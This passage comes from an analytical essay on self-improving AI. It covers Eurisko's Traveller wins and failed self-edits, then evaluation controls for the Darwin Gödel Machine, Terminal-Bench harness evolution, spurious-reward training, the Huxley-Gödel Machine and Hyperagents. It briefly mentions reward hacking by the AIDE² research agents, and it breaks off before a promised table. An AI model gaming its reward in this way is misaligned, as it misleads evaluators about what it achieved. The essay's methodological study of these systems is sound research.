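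Lenat says Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. He says he recognised the importance of the rest and removed mistakes that would have wasted enormous amounts of time before the program corrected them. His 60/40 split of the credit is an impression and does not come from an experiment, so we cannot use it to work out what either would have achieved alone.

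One tactic shows why the division is hard to draw. Small fighter craft normally need a carrier to bring them into battle. The fleet instead used fighters that had just enough equipment to travel by themselves and discarded that equipment on arrival. Lenat links the idea to a general heuristic, R7, that suggests letting one thing fill two roles. But he says Eurisko found the tactic more or less by accident and did not properly appreciate its significance. By the time he wrote the paper, the program had heuristics that he believed would have rated the tactic highly.

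Lenat's judgment was, in effect, part of the rule for accepting heuristics. A heuristic could survive because it helped win simulated battles or because he liked it, and the papers do not record which reason applied to each one. His regular corrections also affected what Eurisko tried next, so discounting the ideas he supplied would not remove all of his contribution.

The second-place fleet is also some evidence that a person could find a similar design without Eurisko. It resembled Eurisko's fleet but was less extreme. It had heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility.

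### New rules in 1982

After the 1981 tournament, the organisers changed the rules to remove the weaknesses Eurisko had exploited. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. The 1982 tournament resembles the transfer tests in later work on coding agents, with the advantage that the organisers chose the new conditions to make the old solution fail.

Lenat's two papers describe what happened to several of the earlier discoveries:

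| Discovery from 1981 | Under the 1982 rules |
|---|---|
| A tiny ship that enemies cannot hit | No longer legal, and of little use without repairs during battle |
| Fighters that need no carrier | No longer legal |
| Warships that double as fuel tenders and swap places with damaged ships | Less useful, because the swap now took time |
| Slow, heavily armoured main ships | Fast ships without armour took their place |
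| Almost no large weapons | Still a winning choice, although large weapons had become much cheaper |
| Choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme | Still useful, and led to an important new ship |

Most of Eurisko's specific lessons failed. One of its early findings had been "more armour is better", but most ships in the second winning fleet had none. Lenat says that most of the general heuristics about the game were still valid, but he describes only one in detail, the rule about nearly extreme values. Eurisko used that rule to quickly design a ship with massive weapons and practically no defence, and this ship led the opponent in the 1982 final to resign.

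A rule this general can still greatly reduce the search. If a ship has 50 parameters with ten possible values each, there are 10⁵⁰ designs. Considering only a nearly minimal and a nearly maximal value for each parameter leaves 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. But Eurisko then has to find out which end of each range is better, which would explain how the same heuristic could lead to heavy armour in one year and none in the next.

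However, the idea came partly from an existing heuristic, R9, which recommends studying extreme cases. Lenat reports that R9 led Eurisko to consider ships with extreme values early on. AM had already used R9 to arrive at prime numbers. Eurisko itself learned that extremes work well in this game and that stopping just short of them works best.

Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules for the 1982 tournament only a week or so before it began, and that a week would not have been enough to find a winning fleet in 1981. If the heuristics from 1981 made a week enough in 1982, Eurisko had become faster at designing fleets. But in 1982 Lenat also started with a working simulator, most of the necessary units and a year's experience of what tends to win. Nobody ran the search under the new rules without the old heuristics, so we cannot tell how much the heuristics contributed.

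There was no third attempt. According to Lenat, the organisers said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again in 1983.

### Mathematics and its own code

Eurisko did less well in mathematics, the subject AM had explored. It started with about 200 mathematical concepts and 50 heuristics, which Lenat and two colleagues had condensed from AM's 243. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand concepts. It rated 200 of them interesting, and human reviewers later agreed. The new concepts included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot.

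One of the 11 is that if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko derived this from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, and finding all the factors of a number, which is slow. The advice is sensible but not specific to mathematics. Lenat reports that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suggests that people had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

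Lenat says that Eurisko would have run better if it had started with the rule about inverse functions. He could have tested this claim about self-improvement by restarting the search with the 11 new heuristics in place and counting the good concepts after another 500 hours, but he does not report such a run.

Eurisko also had access to its own program. Lenat represented its control structure as units so that it could change how it chose topics, tasks and heuristics. This helped Eurisko explain its behaviour and detect when it was stuck in a loop. But its attempts to modify the control code "always resulted in bugs". Lenat attributes this to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

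Eurisko's edits to other parts of its code occasionally succeeded. The program was written in Lisp, which has one test for whether two items have equal contents and a faster one for whether they are the same item in memory. Eurisko found that the faster test is a special case of the slower one and tried substituting it in its own code. Most substitutions introduced errors, but a few were improvements. The investigation also revealed a fault in Xerox's version of Lisp that made the slower test take longer than it should.

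Lenat concludes that a random change to a large program usually breaks it, and that Eurisko succeeded only with functions he had stored as units. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits ordinary program files, because its base model can already write working code. Eurisko's edits depended much more on how Lenat had arranged the material in advance.

### The admiring and sceptical readings

Admirers can point to more than the tournaments. Eurisko created heuristics, some of which created or corrected others, and it applied the same methods to several unrelated fields. In chip design, it found a compact three-dimensional device that computes two logical functions at once. In a simulation of evolving animals, Lenat saw almost no progress with random mutations but rapid progress once heuristics guided them, though he gives no figures. Johnson describes the program as distilling thousands of experiences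 into something like expert judgment, but acknowledges that Lenat helped.

A sceptic would give more of the credit to Lenat, who wrote the starting heuristics, entered the concepts for each new field and inspected the results. In an online encyclopedia article, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox call the need for so much manual input a severe limit on Eurisko, and say it led Lenat to begin Cyc, a vast database of common-sense knowledge. Lenat also spent years breaking the heuristics into small slots, the change that did most to make Eurisko's self-edits useful. Eurisko defined some new kinds of slot itself, but only after this redesign had begun to work.

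Kenneth Haase, who built a similar program called Cyrano at MIT, took a position between the two. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he argues that using heuristics to repair other heuristics appears to have failed to keep discovery going. He thinks Eurisko came to rely instead on general heuristics whose results could serve as material for further discoveries. But he considers it unfair to condemn Lenat's approach altogether, because heuristics about heuristics still help a program choose productive directions. He adds in *Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO* (1987) that a discovery program will halt if it cannot build on the concepts it produces. By that standard, the number of new heuristics matters less than whether they lead to further useful ones.

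I think the record supports a fairly modest claim, that Eurisko and Lenat together produced winning fleets under two sets of rules and that some of the heuristics Eurisko wrote probably helped. R26 is a plausible example of a heuristic improving itself, though the evidence is Lenat's description and Eurisko's own Worth values, and H59 shows how misleading those values could be. The papers contain no example of a long series of self-edits in which each made the next one better, and the failed edits to the control code are evidence against the idea that Eurisko could improve all its parts.

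A useful experiment would run the 1982 fleet search twice, for the same number of hours and with nobody intervening, once with the heuristics Eurisko learned in 1981 and once without them. This may still be possible, since programmers have found Eurisko's source code and some Traveller files in Stanford's archives, as White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

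## Whether the self-modification caused the gain

Lenat could only guess at his 60% share of the credit for Eurisko's victory, because nobody had run the fleet search without him. Any claim that a system's own edits made it better needs a comparison of that kind, between the edited system and what its developers would have had without the edits. If V(h, m, b) is the true performance of harness h with base model m and a budget of b per task, the effect of edits that turn h₀ into h₁ is

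V(h₁, m, b) − V(h₀, m, b).

A comparison of the original and modified harnesses must use the same model and budget for both. Suppose an agent's score rises from 40% to 60% during a project in which its developers also switch to a newer model and allow three attempts per task instead of one. If the original harness would have reached 57% with the newer model and three attempts, the agent's edits to its harness account for only 3 of the 20 points.

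Four other causes can produce a gain that looks like self-improvement:

- More attempts per task.
- A stronger base model.
- Human work. Developers may write the prompts that suggest edits, supply tools or remove bad changes.
- A weak starting point. If the original harness lacks tools that most developers would include, the edits may only supply what was missing. The edits do cause such a gain, but it is poor evidence that the system could improve a good harness.

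### The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain

Zhang and colleagues used the same base model for the original and final agents in their main comparison, so a model upgrade cannot explain the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. Extra attempts might explain some of it, since the final agent can make up to three attempts at a task and the original agent only one. The paper's two baselines change how the search works, one by using a fixed modifier, and neither gives the original agent more attempts.

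Zhang and colleagues could also have spent the $22,000 that the search cost on running the original agent more times. At about $350 for 60 tasks, that would have paid for roughly 19 attempts at each of the 200 tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks those attempts would have solved, and the agent would have needed a way to choose among its 19 answers to each task without seeing the hidden tests.

Other models and people also contributed to the edits. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 to propose new features because it reasoned better than the other models available. They instructed it that the workflow should not force the agent to use a particular tool, and for Polyglot they added advice on how to define a tool correctly. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits, but o3-mini used them in the tests. The model swaps described earlier showed that Claude was the stronger of the two on Polyglot.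 The run therefore shows that a stronger model can write a better harness for a weaker one, which is not quite the same as an agent improving itself.

The starting point was weak too, since the original agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it. When Anthropic built its own harness for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it got the highest reliability from a tool that replaces one piece of text with another, but only if the original text appears exactly once in the file. The final Darwin Gödel Machine agent has a tool that follows the same rule and uses the same names, old_str and new_str, for its two inputs. The search may have found this design independently, or the base model may have learned it in training. Either way, a developer could have added the tool by hand.

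### Equal budgets on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* directly tests whether editing a harness is better than trying again. The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and allowed each method five attempts per task. Every method started from the same harness, which gave the model only a shell.

- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts at each task.
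- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, and the model sees a summary of the previous attempt each time.
- Harness evolution attempts every task once per round for five rounds, and revises one shared harness between rounds.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task after every attempt.

The researchers used AHE for harness evolution, the method that HarnessCompass outperformed in the experiment described earlier. They switched off a component that searches for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark, because the system would otherwise have been credited with other people's work.

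They ran everything twice with each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In one condition, the methods had no access to the tests that grade the tasks, so the models had to judge their own attempts. In the other, the test results guided the revisions and helped choose the final answer. The table shows averages over the three models. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved by at least one of five attempts.

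| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

With tests available, repeated sampling scores 82.0% and harness evolution scores 69.7%, but the comparison is unfair to the evolved harness, whose score is the success rate of a single attempt. Repeated sampling submits whichever of its five attempts passes the tests, so its pass@1 equals its pass@5.

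The difference is smaller when the number of attempts is equal. With one attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks and the starting harness solved 67.6%. With five attempts, repeated sampling with the starting harness solved 82.0%, while the five rounds of harness evolution together solved 79.0%. Revising the answer through sequential refinement solved 87.1%, so it was more useful on these tasks than revising the harness.

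Even the 2.1-point gain for a single attempt may not be real. GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% with the starting harness in one set of runs and 56.9% in another, although nothing had changed. The researchers also picked the best of the five harness versions by its score on the same tasks, which tends to exaggerate its advantage.

They then repeated harness evolution with 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 held out. The held-out score rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% both before and after. In the HarnessCompass experiment, AHE gained 3.1 points on 450 held-out tasks after 20 rounds. The two results may not conflict, because a test on 34 tasks could miss a real gain of that size.

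The condition without tests is closer to ordinary use, where the correct answers aren't known in advance. Without tests, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original on average, and with GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Repeated sampling, with each model choosing its own best attempt, improved all three models' results.

The result changed little with a larger budget. With ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.6, the held-out score went from 63.3% to 63.0%. When tests were available, harness scaling solved 94.4% of tasks in ten attempts and sequential refinement solved 93.1%, a difference of about one task.

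The edits were mostly sensible. On a task that required compiling a large program, the agent first installed the wrong version of a program it needed and ran out of time. Harness scaling recorded the right version and the right order of steps, and the third attempt succeeded. A note like this helps with that task but not with most others. The researchers found that many edits stored fixes like this, often ones a competent agent could work out again for itself, while the hardest tasks stayed unsolved.

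Repeated sampling takes five attempts on every new task, whereas a harness has to be evolved only once. This is a good reason to evolve a harness if it helps with new tasks, but in the Terminal-Bench experiment it apparently did not. The argument is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agent it evolved on SWE-bench doubled the score on Polyglot without further search.

### Why games gave a different result

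The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Its score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 0.25.

Each agent had up to 2,000 actions per game on the 25 public games. In the control runs the harness stayed fixed. In the others, the agent could write notes, instructions and tools for itself at any point in the game:

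| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Notes only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, instructions and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, full freedom to edit raised the score in 19 games and lowered it in four, which is very unlikely to be chance. This is much better causal evidence than a before-and-after score, because the runs used the same model, starting harness and number of actions, and differed only in permission to edit.

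The game tr87 shows what the tools added. GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, each five cells wide, but it misjudged their size by eye. When it could write only notes, it recorded long lists of failed combinations and finished one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote a short program that read the cells exactly and compared symbols after rotating and reflecting them. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

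The agents had equal budgets of game actions but not necessarily of computation, since thinking and running tools did not count as actions. Claude Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 132 times per game and GPT-5.6 Terra about 197 times. The agents with a fixed harness could also think for as long as they liked between actions, so it is unclear how much any difference in computation matters. The self-modifying agents built a new harness for every game, so the experiment measures how well an agent adapts to a single game by modifying itself. It did not test whether the tools from one game help in another.

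A second set of games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, used a stricter budget. The agent had 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game such as NetHack, and time spent editing the harness counted towards the 12 hours. Average scores over five games rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Three of the ten individual scores fell.

The researchers offer three reasons for the difference between games and Terminal-Bench. Agents already did well on Terminal-Bench, so there was less room to improve. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that these models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, which a new harness cannot fix. Games also have unfamiliar rules for the agent to learn, and they give it detailed feedback to learn from after each action or submission.

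This account is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate any of the three reasons. The game experiments also used better starting harnesses and mostly newer models, and they tested harness scaling rather than a shared harness. Harness scaling adapts to one task at a time. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 gained on EdgeBench but not on the held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. The choice of method probably matters more, since even on Terminal-Bench, harness scaling did almost as well as sequential refinement.

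The ARC-AGI-3 results also show how much a base model can contribute. The notes-only harness, VISTA, scored 59.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, but its developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.0. If the settings were comparable, upgrading the model added about 41 points, more than the 34 points Claude Opus 4.8 gained by editing its own harness.

### Gains from changes to the weights

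When a system changes its own weights, the comparison has to separate what it learned from what it could already do. Models are often trained in mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A higher score after this training does not by itself show that the model learned from the information about which answers were right.

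*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by assigning rewards by coin toss. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching labels known to be wrong by 24.1. Judged against random rewards, the information in the correct rewards accounted for 7.7 of the 29.1 points.

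The effect depended on the model and the benchmark. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were newer than the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from any reward that did not use the correct answers, and clearly more from rewards that did.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, about 90% or more included code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about eight points, and a rise to 100% about 11.5. More frequent use of code could therefore explain at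 most around half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

Random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text. With a limit of 20%, for instance, a word with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, but a word at 90% can rise to 100%, because that is a relative increase of only 11%.

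Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found support for this explanation. Under random rewards, two algorithms without such a limit left the same model's performance flat, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO also drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

Other researchers point to contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for Llama. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, the Qwen model could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on another benchmark, LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same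 questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. A change in answer format could explain that.

The newest reply shows that contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive versions of an OLMo model with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data. They compared a version from the end of the main training phase with one from shortly afterwards, when the training data had begun to include more mathematics and other selected material. Both versions learned from the same answers and random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The starting model therefore affects the gain even when the training signal is the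 same.

The results also varied widely between runs. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but in its best run it rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Reporting only that run would greatly overstate the usual effect. Identifying the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which the random rewards were meant to withhold.

### Understated baselines

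A gain also looks too large if the starting score is measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven prominent papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than other evaluations had. Some of the untrained models, when properly tested, scored higher than the trained ones. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but other evaluations usually put it at about 64%. Against that baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to about 14.

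These smaller figures are not reliable estimates either, because they come from comparing scores from two different evaluations. The settings that raised the untrained model's score might have raised the trained model's score too. A reliable estimate requires running both models on the same test under the same good settings, but Chandak and colleagues compared published scores.

There is good evidence that test settings alone can change a model's score substantially. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without any training. Training the model with random rewards raised the score only slightly more.

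Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a smaller Qwen model on a single mathematics problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The conference version of the paper attributes all but 8.6 of these 37.6 points to correcting the format of the answers, so although the model became more useful, most of the gain did not come from better mathematics.

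### Control runs

For edits to a harness, developers can test the rival causes separately:

- Run the original harness with as many attempts as the final one gets, the same feedback and the same rule for choosing an answer.
- If the base model changed, run both harnesses with both models.
- Give the original harness a standard set of human-written tools, then see whether the search still finds improvements.
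- Repeat the search with nobody intervening and with design advice removed from the prompts.

For changes to the weights, the equivalent controls are training with random rewards and giving the untrained model the best prompt and answer format developers can find. Both controls need several runs because results with random rewards vary widely.

Some of these controls are cheap. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, one attempt at all 200 SWE-bench tasks costs about $1,200. Giving the original agent up to three attempts would cost at most about $3,500, while repeating the search would cost about $22,000.

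Even with a full set of controls, we may not be able to assign the edits a fixed share of the credit, because the effect of one change can depend on another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent solved 20.0% of SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while its final agent solved 50.0% and 59.5%, respectively. The edits therefore added 30.0 points with the older model and 40.5 with the newer one. Neither figure is a more correct measure of the edits' contribution, so it is better to report all four scores than to divide the credit. The same caution applies when a company credits AI with a share of its progress.

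## Whether the system gets better at improving itself

A system improves itself recursively if its earlier edits make its later improvements larger, more frequent or less resource-intensive. Suppose an agent's score rises by five points in each of ten rounds, and each round uses the same amount of resources. The agent has become much better at its tasks, but these figures alone don't show that it has become better at improving itself.

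The Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2023 system, was an early attempt to measure the improver directly. Its improver was a short program that took another program, used a language model to write several candidate improvements and returned the one with the highest score. Eric Zelikman and his colleagues ran the improver on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. The average results rose over several rounds when the language model was GPT-4, but fell with weaker models such as GPT-3.5. Losses can compound in such a loop as well as gains, because each new improver makes the next edit even if it is worse than the previous one.

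### Is a better coder a better self-editor?

The Darwin Gödel Machine never scores its agents as improvers. Zhang and colleagues score only their work on benchmark tasks, and rely on the key assumption mentioned earlier to connect the two. It rests on three premises:

1. A higher benchmark score means that the agent is better at coding.
2. Editing its own code is a coding task, so an agent that codes better also edits itself better.
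3. Better self-editing leads to better agents.

The transfer tests support the first premise for the SWE-bench agent, which also did well on Polyglot, but less so for the Polyglot agent, whose gain nearly vanished with other base models.

The second premise is plausible, since a tool that replaces a single line is as useful for editing the agent's own files as for editing other code. But a SWE-bench task describes a specific fault, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. A request to give the agent a better memory has no such test, and the effect of the change can be seen only when the modified agent attempts other tasks.

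The third premise holds only if poor coding is what limits progress. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model, o1, chooses each new feature by following a fixed prompt that the agents cannot edit. Even a perfect coder in this system would carry out o1's bad ideas along with its good ones.

The Polyglot run fits the argument poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits in that run, so self-editing should have depended on the agent's skill with Claude. Yet the final agent beat the original by only 1.3 points when both used Claude. If the benchmark measures self-editing ability, that ability hardly changed.

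Zhang and colleagues tested self-editing more directly with a run in which the original agent made every edit. The search still built up an archive of agents and chose which one to modify. They also tried two other changes to the search, in which the agents did edit themselves:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
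| Always edit the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, and the Polyglot score rose 14 points, compared with 24. A fixed editor can produce more than half of each gain. Self-editing may have added the other 11 and 10 points, although always editing the top-scoring agent reduced the gains by about as much as removing self-editing did.

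These are single runs, and a difference of ten points on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If runs with the fixed editor vary as little, the difference is unlikely to be luck. But a search that depends on one or two discoveries could vary much more, and nobody has measured how much the fixed-editor runs vary.

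Even a reliable difference would not necessarily show compounding. The original agent's whole-file editing tool becomes harder to use as the code grows, which could explain why the run with the fixed editor improved early and then levelled off. In that case, self-editing helped because it replaced a bad tool once, and a fixed editor with a good tool might have done just as well. Using OpenHands or another competent agent as the fixed editor would test this.

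Zhang and colleagues also report how often an edit produced an agent that could still edit code. The share was 51.3% (41 of 80 new agents) in the full system and 32.5% (26 of 80) when the original agent did the editing. It was also 32.5% in a run where agents edited themselves but the search always chose the latest working agent. The share evidently depends on which agents are chosen for editing as well as on which agent edits them, so the full system's higher share is not clear evidence that improvements became more frequent.

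### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score can be a dead end, while a mediocre one can be the ancestor of the best agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by what its descendants achieve. They call this potential metaproductivity, and measure it over the agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. In its simplest form, clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is

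CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′)], with the maximum over all a′ in C(T_end, a).

T is the family tree of agents so far, and a is the agent the search edits next. T_end is the tree when the budget runs out, C(T_end, a) is the clade of a in that tree, and U(a′) is the task score of agent a′. E is the average over the ways the search might go from here. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent in the clade at the end of the search.

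Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They make the simplifying assumptions that only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources, and every edit uses the same amount of resources.

Here is a small invented family tree, in which three agents have two children and one grandchild each:

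| Agent | Own score | Children | Grandchild | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45%, 40% | 40% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 45%, 50% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 40%, 50% | 65% | 65% |

A search that edits the top scorer would start with A, although A has the worst descendants and C, the lowest scorer, has the best.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the descendants' scores in advance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP by pooling the results so far of every agent in the clade:

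estimated CMP = tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade.

If every agent in the example has attempted 20 tasks, the estimates are 43.8% for A, 47.5% for B and 46.3% for C. C ranks only second because its weak early members lower the average. To make the estimate more like a maximum, the search gives more tests to agents that are doing well. If C's grandchild attempts another 40 tasks and again solves 65% of them, C's estimate rises to 52.5%. The search also adds some randomness when choosing which agent to edit, so that it doesn't abandon a clade because of a few bad results.

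Wang and colleagues ran three systems, then checked how well each system's measure of an agent's promise had predicted the score of that agent's best descendant. The third system in the table, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always edits its highest-scoring agent.

| Search | What guides it | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |
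| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |

A correlation between 0.27 and 0.44 means that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, which is weak support for the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The true relationship between agents' scores and their best descendants' scores may be stronger, because noisy measurements weaken a correlation. If half the variation in both sets of scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. The clade estimate suffers less from noise because it pools more results. Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so the prediction isn't circular, but the estimate still uses results from other descendants, which do not exist when an agent is new. The correlations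 also give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without this weighting, the clade estimate's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 for the agents' own scores.

An agent can have high metaproductivity in this sense without being good at editing itself. Its descendants inherit its code, so if it starts with a good set of tools, they will tend to score highly even if its edits add nothing. To isolate editing skill, evaluators have to subtract the starting score or give different improvers the same agent to work on.

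Using the clade estimate brought a modest benefit. With 800 task attempts per search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%. In Ren and colleagues' later experiment, the two systems scored within about two points of each other on all three benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used far less allocated processor time, 517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench, but part of that reduction comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

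### Moving the improver to a new kind of task

The argument that self-editing is coding does not apply to an agent whose task is something else. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own software. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Hyperagents*, first published in March, by splitting the system into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the code. Both belong to one program, called a hyperagent, and the meta agent can rewrite all of it, including itself. The system, DGM-H, keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive but does not use a fixed prompt to choose the edits.

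To measure the meta agent alone, the researchers froze it and let it produce up to k new task agents from a given starting agent. Its score, called improvement@k, is

imp@k = (test score of the best new task agent) − (test score of the starting task agent).

The new agent selected was the one that did best on separate validation tasks. Because the meta agent stays the same throughout, a higher value means it was better at improving agents from the start.

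DGM-H first developed hyperagents on two jobs: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated robot. From each of five runs, the researchers chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less weight to improvements that came many edits later. They then moved the five hyperagents to a new job, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave each 50 rounds. They also moved each half of the program separately to find out which half mattered.

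| What they moved to the new job | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original task agent and meta agent) | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This is much better evidence than a rising task score. All five experienced meta agents did far better than any of the original ones, though they all started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds. The new job was also quite different from the ones the experienced agents had developed on.

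Their new features may explain why. One meta agent had written a tracker that compared scores across generations. Another feature was a memory for conclusions and plans, which is useful for any task. In one entry, the meta agent noted that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh on papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that it should combine the two.

Much of the 0.62 gain may come from fixing the answer format, however. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so that score is weak evidence of how well its base model can grade mathematics. The original meta agent was also extremely basic, with instructions that amounted to little more than "modify any part of the codebase". The experiment shows that DGM-H turned a very poor improver into a competent one, but it does not show that DGM-H could make a competent improver better.

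A longer experiment came closer to testing that. The researchers ran DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the meta agents keep editing themselves. Runs that began with experienced hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original hyperagent. The difference was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have given an early advantage that mattered less as the search went on.

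In another run, an experienced meta agent started with a strong human-designed grader and raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700 and its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. No run gave the original meta agent the same grader, so it is unclear how much the experience contributed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Later work by other researchers, such as *MetaShare* (2026), uses the system as a baseline.

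### The AIDE research agents

*Hyperagents* started from a deliberately simple program. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from the company Weco AI, compares its own results with a much stronger baseline, an agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years. AIDE agents do machine learning research by writing a program, measuring its performance and revising it until their budget runs out. The study's system, AIDE², rewrites the agent itself and keeps a change only if it raises the average score on private data.

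In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The score used for selection rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-designed agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The researchers tested the starting agent (version 0), the best agent from the first half of the run (version 47) and the final agent (version 85) on four benchmarks not used in the search. The last row of the table shows the decline in reward hacking mentioned earlier.

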